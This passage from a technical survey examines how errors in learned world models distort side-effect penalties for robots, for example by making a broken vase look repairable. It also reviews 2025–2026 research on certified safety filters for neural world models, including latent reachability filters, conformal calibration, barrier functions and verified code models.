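| 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

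At any fixed discount factor γ below 1, the error shrinks to 0 as the model improves. At γ = 1, it stays at 1 until p is exactly 0, because a vase with any constant chance of mending will mend eventually. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses the same kind of two-state process to show that a long-run probability can jump from 0 to 1. It also notes that bounds that depend on the discount factor become trivial as that factor approaches 1.

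For a nearly perfect model, the jump is always towards optimism. The chance of reaching a target within n steps changes smoothly with the transition probabilities, and the chance of ever reaching it is the limit of these chances as n grows. A model close enough to the world therefore can't underestimate the chance of ever reaching the target by much. But it can overestimate that chance by including false routes to the target that take an extremely long time, and so treat permanent damage as repairable. How close the model must be depends on the rarest transitions in the world.

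More observation doesn't settle whether a loss is permanent. If a robot observes a broken vase for a million steps and it never mends, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of mending per step is about three in a million. The chance could still be 0 or any value up to that bound, and every value above 0 gives a reachability of 1.

### Models that rule nothing out

Neural networks usually produce probabilities with the softmax function, which gives outcome i the probability e^(z_i)/Σ_j e^(z_j), where the z's are the network's scores. Since e^z is never 0, every outcome gets a probability above 0.

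Suppose a finite model gives every next state a positive probability under every action, and let m be the smallest of these probabilities. Whatever the agent does, its chance of missing a target state y at any one step is at most 1 − m, so its chance of not having reached y after n steps is at most (1 − m)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. At γ = 1, every state therefore has a reachability of 1 from every other state.

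Each term of relative reachability is then max(1 − 1, 0) = 0. A checker would correctly calculate that, in this model, the penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred is 0. The future-task penalty is also 0, because the agent and the reference agent both reach every goal eventually. Attainable utility needs a long-run average reward at γ = 1, since total rewards can be infinite. The agent can always travel to any state it would rather have started from, and the trip doesn't affect the average. The best achievable average is therefore the same from every state, which makes the attainable utility penalty 0 as well.

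The predicted chance of damage also becomes useless. If "vase broken" is one of the model's states, every policy eventually reaches it, even one that keeps the robot still, so the upper bound on the probability of ever breaking the vase is 1.

Further training can shrink the false probabilities but not remove them. An outcome whose score is 20 below the highest has a probability of at most about 0.000000002. At that probability, the broken vase in the model would take about 500 million steps to mend, but the intact vase would still have a reachability of 1. Computer arithmetic rounds small enough probabilities to 0, which in single precision happens when the score is roughly 100 below the highest, so whether the damage counted as permanent would then depend on the number format.

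### When similar states stop being similar

The same jump affects decisions about which states to merge. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) study processes with labelled states and transition probabilities but no actions. They measure the distance between two states with an undiscounted variant of the bisimulation metric. Two copies of the process run side by side, one from each state, and their random outcomes may be linked in any way that preserves each copy's own probabilities. The distance is the smallest achievable probability that the copies ever show different labels. The two states' chances of ever reaching a given label differ by at most this distance.

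In one of their examples, two states have the same label and each leads only back to itself, so the distance between them is 0. If one of them gains any chance ε of moving to a differently labelled state, however small, the distance becomes 1, as with the mending vase. Other errors have little effect on the distance. For example, if two processes each flip a coin until the first tails, and the probability of tails is 0.5 in one and 0.5 + ε in the other, the distance is at most 2ε.

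If the tossing never stops, any bias makes the distance jump from 0 to 1, even though the error adds no new transition. A coin that lands on tails 51% of the time gives about 51,000 tails in 100,000 tosses, which a fair coin almost never does. A smaller bias just takes more tosses to detect.

States that differ from the start can have the same problem. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a state s is at distance 0.05 from both t and u. A checker that tolerates errors of 0.1 could compute a probability for s and reuse it for t and u. Under a small error ε, the distance from s to t grows in proportion to ε, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1.

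The same thing can happen with a vase. Suppose the vase in s is locked in a cabinet and never breaks. In u it breaks immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays on a shelf forever. The distance between s and u is 0.05. If the vase on the shelf has even a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step, it will eventually break, and the distance rises to 1.

### The condition for continuity

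Two copies running side by side may eventually show different labels, reach the same state, or stay in different states forever while showing the same labels. The third outcome makes a jump possible. Once the copies are in the same state, any error in that state's transition probabilities affects both equally, so they can move together from then on. Copies in different states can be subject to different errors, which can separate them over unlimited time.

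In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues defined two states as robustly bisimilar if two copies of the process, one started from each state, can be linked so that they reach the same state with probability 1. They proved that the distance between such states stays small under small errors. For any small x, the copies meet within some finite number of steps with probability at least 1 − x. If the error is small enough, each path to such a meeting keeps at least 1 − x times its original probability. The copies then still meet with probability at least (1 − x)², which is at least 1 − 2x, so the distance is at most 2x.

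The 2026 paper proves the converse, so robust bisimilarity is the exact condition for continuity between bisimilar states. It also extends the condition to all pairs of states. If the distance between two states is d, the copies can meet with probability at most 1 − d. The distance is continuous exactly when some way of linking the copies reaches this maximum, which leaves no probability that they stay apart but look alike forever. In one of the paper's examples, the distance is ¼ and the copies can meet with probability at most ¼. The remaining ½ is the probability that they stay apart but look alike, and a tiny error can add all of it to the distance, raising it to ¾.

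This condition is useful for side effects because it makes merging remove passing noise but keep permanent differences, without anyone having to list those differences. Ordinary merging combines the states with the vase intact and broken if no label mentions the vase and the robot's policy never touches it. But those two states are not robustly bisimilar, because a run with a broken vase never reaches the same state as a run with an intact one. If clouds outside the window change at random and independently at each step, robust merging still combines states that differ only in the clouds, because runs from them can reach the same state at the next step. Robust merging also keeps harmless permanent differences, such as a scratch on the floor, and it can't recover information about the vase that the encoder has already discarded.

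### How the tests performed

Both conditions can be checked in time polynomial in the number of states. The 2025 algorithm starts with all bisimilar pairs and repeatedly removes pairs that can't lead to a meeting. For n states, its running time grows at most as n⁶. The 2026 algorithm starts a list with the pairs that the 2025 algorithm removes, then adds any other pair for which every optimal way of linking the next states can lead to a pair already on the list. The pairs left off the list are the continuous ones.

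Fatmi and colleagues added robust bisimilarity to the model checker PRISM and ran it on 170 models, mostly of protocols and randomised algorithms. The computation finished in under a minute on 152 of them and ran out of memory on ten. The table gives four cases where robust merging left more states than ordinary merging.

| Model | Original states | After ordinary merging | After robust merging | Time for robust merging |
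|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission protocol | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 103 seconds |
| Anonymity protocol | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 49 minutes |
| Set isolation | 8,196 | 19 | 27 | 22 seconds |
| Oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 | 0.1 seconds |

Just over half of the reduction from ordinary merging in the retransmission protocol, and about a third in the anonymity protocol, depended on the probabilities being exactly right.

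The test for all pairs requires computing the distances first, which limited the 2026 experiments to much smaller models. Among the models where the two kinds of merging gave different results, the largest had 173 states, and the distance was continuous for only 8.3% of its pairs. In a 57-state oscillator model, it was continuous for 94.6% of pairs. The continuity check usually took less time than computing the distances, though for one protocol the check took 253 seconds and the distances took 156. The latent models of Delgrange and colleagues had 512 to 65,536 states, so robust merging might be feasible for some of them, but the full test would be much harder.

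We learn little from a softmax model passing the test. Every transition is possible in such a model, so copies that would otherwise look alike forever can always be linked so that they meet, and every pair passes. Continuity guarantees small changes only when the errors are small enough, which here can mean smaller than the probability of the model's rarest transition. If the model's vase mends with probability 0.001, changing this to 0.0005 leaves the reachability at 1. The true probability is 0, just outside the range where the reachability stays the same. Fatmi and colleagues leave for future work a bound on how far a distance can jump.

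### What a choice of actions adds

A labelled Markov chain has no actions, so a designer has to fix the robot's policy before applying these results. The results then leave out what the robot could do under other policies, as the on-policy metrics do. Testing every policy is impractical because, with 512 states and two actions, there are 2^512 ways to assign one action to each state.

A small error can also change which policy is best. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to a vase. A robot can either keep holding the vase or put it on a sloping shelf. In the real world, the vase never breaks while the robot holds it and always breaks if put on the shelf. In the model, the robot has a chance δ of dropping the vase at each step, and the vase has the same chance δ of coming to rest on the shelf,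 where it would be safe forever.

In the model, the robot maximises the probability that the vase never breaks by using the shelf at once. This succeeds with probability δ, while holding the vase forever is certain to fail. In the real world, using the shelf at once is certain to break the vase. This is true for every positive δ, however small.

Alur and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can offer the usual kind of guarantee for goals such as "never reach a bad state" or "eventually reach a good one". For discounted rewards, some algorithms produce only a limited number of poor policies, and the limit depends only on the numbers of states and actions and on the desired accuracy and confidence. No such limit exists for these goals, because the world may contain transitions too rare to appear in any given amount of data. A guarantee therefore requires either a different goal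 or extra knowledge about the world.

### Ways round the jump

If the checker uses a finite horizon, counting only what happens within H steps, small errors have small effects again. With p = 0.001, the broken vase in the model mends within 100 steps with probability 0.095, and within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63. By the earlier overlap bound, the error stays below 0.05 over 100 steps if the model misplaces no more than 0.0005 of the probability per step. However, with a 100-step horizon, the checker treats a repair that takes 101 steps as impossible and a vase that falls on step 101 as safe.

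*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that some such restriction is unavoidable without extra knowledge. The paper studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that can express goals such as "the vase never breaks". An algorithm can learn to meet an LTL goal in every environment from a reasonable number of samples only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal has been met.

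A discount factor γ below 1 also restores continuity, both for reachability and for the bisimilarity distance, by gradually reducing the weight of later steps. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) proves that discounted LTL is learnable, because whatever happens after log ε/log γ steps changes the result by at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is 299 steps.

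A vase that someone will certainly replace after 300 steps therefore counts as 95% lost. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this problem but requires a more accurate model. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, p must be about ten times smaller to keep the error for the mending vase below 0.05. A designer also cannot calculate a high enough γ in advance. For temporal-logic goals, Alur and colleagues describe methods that find the right policy once γ exceeds some value, but that value depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

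**Proof that some transitions are impossible.** A designer who knows that broken vases never mend can force that probability to exactly 0 in the model. If model and world agree on which transitions are possible, Chatterjee proves that the error in any reachability probability at γ = 1 is at most

(1 + ε/η)^(2n) − 1,

where ε is the largest error in a single transition probability, η is the smallest positive probability in the model, and n is the number of states. The bound covers processes with actions and even games between two players.

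The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the probability of reaching a target is one polynomial in the transition probabilities divided by another. Each polynomial has degree at most n and no negative coefficients. If no transition probability changes by more than a factor of 1 + ε/η, each polynomial changes by at most that factor to the power n, so their ratio changes by at most that factor to the power 2n. The argument fails for the mending vase because no finite factor turns 0 into a positive number.

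For a two-state vase world with η = 0.10, an ε of about 0.0012 keeps the error within 0.05. With 512 states and η = 0.001, the same limit requires an ε of about 0.00000005. The bound applies to one reachability question at a time, so it doesn't contradict the example of the two coins, where the distance covers tests of unlimited length.

Chatterjee argues that engineers often know which variables a system can change at each step, even if they don't know the probabilities. The claim is less plausible for learned latent states, because nobody chose what they mean. The label bits that Delgrange and colleagues reserve are an exception. A designer could forbid the bit for "vase broken" from switching back, but would still have to list the vase as something that matters.

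A checker can also treat every probability below some threshold as 0. This is justified if the designer knows that no real transition has a positive probability below that threshold. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists several earlier methods that use such a minimum to obtain guarantees without a horizon. If the minimum is 0.001, about 3,000 tries without a particular outcome are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence.

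We can't confirm from data that the minimum is correct. If a vase breaks with probability 0.0005 per step, a minimum of 0.001 removes the breakage from the model, even though the vase has a 99% chance of breaking within 10,000 steps. Moss that grows back with probability 0.0005 per step would count as permanently lost. The jump in reachability also remains, since estimates of 0.0009 and 0.0011 for the same transition give values of 0 and 1.

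| Remedy | Reachability of "intact" from "broken" if the model has p = 0.001 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 100 steps | 0.095 | Repairs and damage after step 100 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.090 | The difference between delay and loss |
| Proof that mending is impossible | 0 | Any case where nobody has such a proof |
| Threshold of 0.002 | 0 | Rare damage and slow recovery |

A checker can use different remedies for different parts of the penalty. It could limit the probability of damage over a finite mission, then use the recursion over error sets at γ = 1 to find the least reachability that remains. Suppose the true process may differ from the model by 0.001 of the probability per step. If the robot can push a box back in ten steps, the lower limit is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, so the delay adds almost nothing to the penalty. For a broken vase, the error set includes a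 process in which it never mends, so the lower limit is 0 and the penalty includes the full loss.

The upper limits for the baseline still jump. The same error set includes processes in which every broken vase mends, so the checker would also count vases that were broken before the robot arrived as damage by the robot. Avoiding that requires proof that those vases can't mend.

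## What has been certified for neural world models, 2025 to 2026

Neural world models that predict from camera images rarely meet the conditions for the bounds in the earlier sections. Since 2025, robotics researchers have been working out what they can still guarantee for such models. Most of their guarantees are about staying out of a failure set, which is a set of states that someone has marked as unacceptable, such as "vase broken". A side-effect penalty depends instead on what the robot could still do after acting.

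### Latent safety filters

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It uses a margin function ℓ, which is negative in the failure set and positive elsewhere. The safety value of a state is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. This is the worst margin the robot will ever encounter if it always takes the safest action, so a negative value means that failure is inevitable. A safety filter computes V for the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the value is above a threshold, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise the filter substitutes the safest action.

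Computing V normally requires equations for the dynamics and the failure set, and nobody has these equations for an open bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with learned components. A world model predicts the next latent state, and a classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning then finds V and the safest actions using only runs simulated in the world model.

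They tested these latent safety filters on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a simulated arm working among objects it must not topple, and a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The learned safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from none to about 3% of the unsafe states. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation, leaving more than a third of them. People steering the real arm by remote control could grasp and lift the bag freely, while the filter corrected movements that would have spilled it.

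None of this is a proof about the real arm. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution for V would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their solution is also approximate, because the latent state has many dimensions (544 in the car task). In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways to check robot behaviour. They class latent safety filters among signals that describe the model itself and are only indirectly related to the task.

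For a vase, a failure set has one clear advantage over a penalty: the model's false prediction that broken vases mend would do no harm. V takes a minimum over time, so a state with a broken vase has a negative value whatever the model predicts afterwards. The same false prediction halved the computed penalty for the target "intact".

A further problem arises when the model's predictions are random, because Nakamura and colleagues then average V over the possible next states. Let ℓ be 1 while the vase is intact and −1 once it is broken. If the robot faces no further risks, a pass through the gap with a 10% chance of breakage has an average value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A filter with a threshold of 0 would approve this pass and any other with a chance of breakage below 50%. They mention that the filter could use the worst of several samples instead. But if the model's predicted chance of breakage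 is 2%, ten samples would include a broken vase only 18% of the time.

Delay matters too, because they add a discount factor to make V learnable:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

With the same margins, a robot that is certain to break the vase in k steps has a value of 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.99, this value is positive when k is at least 69, so the filter would treat the robot as safe.

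### Filters that allow for wrong predictions

A filter trained inside a model inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data from a simulated car that never drove into one of two failure regions. The model predicted that a car entering that region would jump to a safe place.

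UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, so the robot avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. It sets the threshold with a conformal method, using held-out calibration runs. If new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, a familiar transition falls below the threshold with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

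In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery zone in a simulated car's path that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error the robot can observe, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius, then finds the lowest V among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction. Larger errors therefore make the robot more cautious.

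In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm must place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared. When they changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter, but its arm often stalled before finishing. They also did 480 runs on a real arm, replaying recorded movements that throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

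Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT),

provided the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that their order carries no information. Here α is the target error rate, λ controls how fast the radius adapts, and the other two constants come from calibration. With the settings from the vase task, the limit is 0.3 + 17/T, with 95% confidence. For 100 steps, that allows the error to exceed the radius 47% of the time. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 0.45 + 17/T with 75% confidence, which is vacuous for the first two seconds at 15 steps per second.

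Even if the error stays within the radius, the robot may still be unsafe. The search covers errors in the next latent state, but V comes from the same faulty model and may be wrong throughout the region. The search also uses gradient descent, which can miss the lowest value. If the encoder gives broken and intact vases the same latent state, the prediction may still match the observation after the vase breaks, giving an observed error of 0. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's interventions can violate exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

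### Keeping a margin for the model's error

A proof is possible given a worst-case limit on the model's error. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) study deterministic systems in which a fixed controller chooses actions from the latent state. They encode the true next state, compare it with the latent model's prediction, and take the largest distance between the two over a chosen set of states. We call this maximum Δ. It resembles DeepMDP's global transition loss, except that it covers only the actions the controller takes.

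A barrier function h assigns a number to each latent state and is at least 0 in the region where the robot should stay. The controller must prevent it from falling too fast in the model, so that h(next) ≥ (1 − ρ)h(now) for some ρ between 0 and 1. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the model's error can lower the next value by at most LΔ. In the real system,

h(next) ≥ (1 − ρ)h(now) − LΔ.

If h(now) is at least −LΔ/ρ, the right-hand side is also at least −LΔ/ρ. A robot that starts in the region where h ≥ −LΔ/ρ therefore never leaves it. The robot stays safe if that slightly larger region contains no unsafe states, so the barrier must have a margin of LΔ/ρ from the unsafe set.

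This guarantee involves no horizon or discount factor. The margin has the same form as Δ/(1 − K), with K = 1 − ρ, which is the limit on rollout error when the dynamics shrink old errors. Here the controller shrinks them by pushing the robot back from the edge.

If h measures clearance from the vase in metres, with L = 1, ρ = 0.05 and a model error of 1 centimetre, the margin is 20 centimetres. If the narrow gap leaves only 10 centimetres between the robot and the vase, this barrier can't certify it, but may certify the detour. Certifying the gap would require a model error of at most half a centimetre. The DeepMDP formula required an error of a quarter of a micrometre in a similar example, because it had to cover what happens when the robot hits the vase, while the barrier only has to cover the region where it doesn't.

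The encoder must also distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. If an encoder merges intact and broken vases everywhere, no latent state is safe and no certificate exists. A side-effect penalty computed from the same encoder would be 0, so breaking a vase would appear to have no side effect. Refusing to certify is better, but a designer can discover the problem only by examining the true states that map to each latent state.

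Lutkus and colleagues illustrate their theory by balancing a pole on a cart and preventing two vehicles from colliding. For a world model trained on images, the open problem is Δ, which is again a worst case over states. The proof also doesn't cover breakages that happen by chance.

### What merged states cost a filter

A filter can always meet a safety target by refusing nearly every action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) ask how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of its latent representation. They draw on a result by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, which adds a second margin, the "fiber defect", to the one from Lutkus and colleagues. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety between a reference state and any reachable state that the encoder maps to the same latent state. It measures worst-case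 representation error, but calculating it requires the true states.

Mootz and colleagues replace it with a count from logged data. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and label each logged action as safe or hazardous. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If a log has 100 safe passes and ten collisions, and 60 of the safe passes share a cell with a collision, the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 60 to reject every collision. It can still accept the other 40, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse.

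To test real filters, they trained a classifier to score the danger of each action and set the refusal threshold by conformal calibration. The threshold was the k-th lowest score among n held-out hazards, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that its score falls below the threshold and the filter accepts the hazard is therefore at most δ. With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, the threshold was the 11th lowest score.

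This bound holds for any encoder and any classifier, however bad. It becomes a bound on leaving the set of recoverable states only if refusing an action is safe, which requires a backup policy that reliably keeps the robot in that set. The backup policy in the experiment was to brake.

In the experiment, a ball moved through a simulated maze with one block in its way. Sensors measured the ball's position and speed, but the block appeared only in camera images. The experiment compared three designs.

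| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder beside the world model | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of reachable goals without a filter, but 37% of all its episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, the two contact rates fell to 6% and 1%.

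The unchanged world model's latent state kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on this latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86% of pairs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the information a latent state needs for a task from the information it needs for safety.

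The overlap depends on cell size, and the unchanged world model's overlap falls to about 85% with twice as many latent cells. A trained classifier can separate actions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies. The results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs in the table.

The column for block hazards matters most for side effects. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, in line with the theorem, but the filter that couldn't detect the block accepted 15.3% of the hazards the block caused. The conformal bound averages over all hazards, so if wall collisions are common and broken vases are rare, a filter can meet the bound while missing most of the broken vases.

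The bound also applies to one action at a time. In the logged data, 16.8% of actions were hazards. If a planner proposed hazards at that rate, the theorem would still allow an average of about 0.2 accepted hazards per 60-action episode. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a planner, because the calibration actions were random and a planner chooses its actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planners for future work.

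### Verified cameras and checked programs

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids learned dynamics by using known equations for a car's motion and learning only what its camera would show. Its world model produces an image from the distance to an obstacle, the car's speed and a few physical conditions such as lighting. A checker can then bound every image the model could produce under those conditions, every braking command the car's neural network could give in response, and every state the car could reach.

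The procedure divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and first searches each cell for a failing run by sampling. If it finds none, it computes a region that is certain to contain all the car's future states. If this region is too large to show whether the cell is safe, the procedure divides the problem further or works backwards from the collision. A verified cell is safe for every starting state in it and every image the model can produce.

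| Image model | Verified cells | Cells with a failure | Unresolved cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale model, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale model, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved colour cells. For the colour model, a simpler network also replaced the benchmark's original network for estimating distance, which uses attention. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was better for driving, however, because its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

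These proofs are about a simulated camera. Akinwande and colleagues found that their colour model reproduced unseen images better than an older model with 130 times as many parameters, but the training and test images all came from a simulator. They say that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces. The proofs also cover only one controller and two state variables. The specification can require the car to reach a goal as well as avoid a failure set. For a policy that puts a box back in its place, a proof that it reaches its goal would show that this option remains open.

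Another approach is to write the dynamics as a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the company Quome, uses a language model to turn written rules into code. The state is a record of named quantities, such as the number of patients in a queue. The system accepts a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared invariant (a condition that must always hold). A second language model can also review the program.

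On three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted the correct state at every step in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time completed none of the runs correctly. On test states far outside its training range, a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions scored 0%, while the programs scored 100%.

A program can also give an impossible event a probability of exactly 0, which a softmax output can't. If the program has no instruction for mending a broken object, the reachability of "intact" from "broken" is 0, and a model checker can calculate the side-effect penalty without error. Programs with random events also store their seed, which settles the ambiguity in the baseline, although the programmer has then assumed how the two futures are linked.

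Schwoebel and colleagues say "verified" means that the program respects its invariants and passes the tests, which doesn't prove that its rules match the world. When they used a weak language model, their checks accepted every program it wrote, yet none of the programs got every branch of the rules right. If nobody writes a rule for the robot's elbow shaking the vase off the shelf, the program will predict an intact vase at every step. Perception is a separate problem, since something has to turn a camera image into the entry "vase: intact". Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to domains where people can write down the dynamics.

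### The certificate that older models had

Engineers were compressing physical systems into a few numbers and predicting from them long before the current world models. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that these older models had the essential parts of a world model and also gave a bound on a prediction's error before anyone acted on it, which the neural versions do not. This is a position paper by an independent researcher, and some of its references are unfinished.

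The main example is a system for cooling a data centre. It identified the patterns that explained most of the variation in readings from about 100 temperature sensors, and used them to describe the whole room with ten numbers or fewer. It then predicted how the temperatures would respond to new settings of the cooling units. Before using each prediction, it calculated an error limit from how far the new settings were from those in its data. The error was a few percent for settings within the tested range and about 10% outside it. The system did not use its predictions beyond a time limit of some tens of seconds.

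Ghosh claims that no accepted method gives a neural dynamics model this kind of certificate. The other work in this section supports this claim. The barrier theorem requires a worst-case error limit but doesn't provide one. UNISafe's disagreement score is available before the robot acts, but it can stay low when the prediction is wrong. Cao and Bansal measure the error only after it has occurred. Akinwande and colleagues compute sound limits on what their networks can output, but not on how far those outputs are from reality.

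Ghosh considers conformal methods the most promising bridge, but notes that they are weakest when the robot does something new. He mentions one formal result for neural encoders, by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero. It proves that a certain training method recovers the world's true variables up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that these variables are Gaussian and that their statistics don't change over time. A vase that is either intact or permanently broken satisfies neither condition. The result also covers only what the encoder represents, so it does not bound the error of any particular prediction.

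The older certificates, however, did not cover every possible world. The data centre model contained constants that engineers had measured in that one building, so using it elsewhere would have meant repeating the measurements. Such models describe a state as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. This suits temperatures that vary smoothly, but Ghosh acknowledges that it fails for strongly nonlinear behaviour. A vase tipping off a shelf is an abrupt change of that sort. He suggests using a neural model to propose actions and a simpler, certified model to veto them.

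### Candidates for the error term

A certificate for a side-effect penalty needs limits on the errors in reachability or auxiliary values at both the current state and the baseline. The table lists what each approach could contribute.

| Approach | Concern | What it could contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | Failure set | A learned estimate of unavoidable failure | Any error limit |
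| Uncertainty-aware filter | Failure set | A warning about unfamiliar predictions | The size of the error |
| Adaptive filter | Failure set | Measured latent errors along the robot's path | Errors for actions not taken |
| Latent barrier | Failure set | The effect of a known one-step error | The one-step error itself |
| Conformal filter | Failure set | A limit on the chance of accepting a hazard | Labels for lost options |
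| Verified image model | Failure set and reaching a goal | Proof for one controller | The gap to the real camera |
| Checked program | Any question about the program | Exact reachability under its rules | Proof that the rules are right |
| Reduced-order model | Accuracy of prediction | An error limit before acting | A version for abrupt damage |

The adaptive filter comes closest to measuring the error in an actual neural world model. A designer could search within the same kind of radius for the lowest auxiliary value near the current state and the highest near the baseline. But the baseline assumes inaction, and the robot can't observe the model's errors about inaction while it is acting. The auxiliary values could also be wrong.

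For options that remain open, the result Lutkus and colleagues prove for Lyapunov functions is more useful than their barrier. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from a target and shrinks as the controller brings the system closer. Suppose a controller for returning a box to its place shrinks this measure by 10% per step in the model, while model error adds at most 0.001 per step. In discrete time, a measure that starts at 1 will be below 0.02 after 44 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reachability of that region is therefore at least 0.99⁴⁴, or about 0.64. Without discounting, it is 1.

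That is a lower limit on what the robot can still achieve, as a certificate requires at the current state. The limit holds in every deterministic world within the stated error, so the jump at γ = 1 doesn't affect it. It still requires a worst-case error limit over the states the controller might visit, and an encoder that doesn't place a damaged box at the target.

Conformal calibration could avoid the need for a worst-case limit if "hazardous" were defined differently. Mootz and colleagues call an action hazardous if the backup policy can't keep the robot safe afterwards. A designer could instead call it hazardous if a chosen policy can't restore the room afterwards. The same theorem would then limit the chance of accepting such an action, provided it is similar to those in the calibration data. At δ = 0.02, calibration requires at least 49 examples in which restoration failed. A test room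 could provide these for boxes stuck in corners, but for vases the designer would have to break 49 of them or use a simulator, whose own error would then need a limit.

These labels would still count damage that would have happened anyway as caused by the robot. Separating that damage from what the robot did cause requires a baseline run. A simulator or a checked program can provide this run exactly, and a test room can approximate it if someone resets the room between runs.
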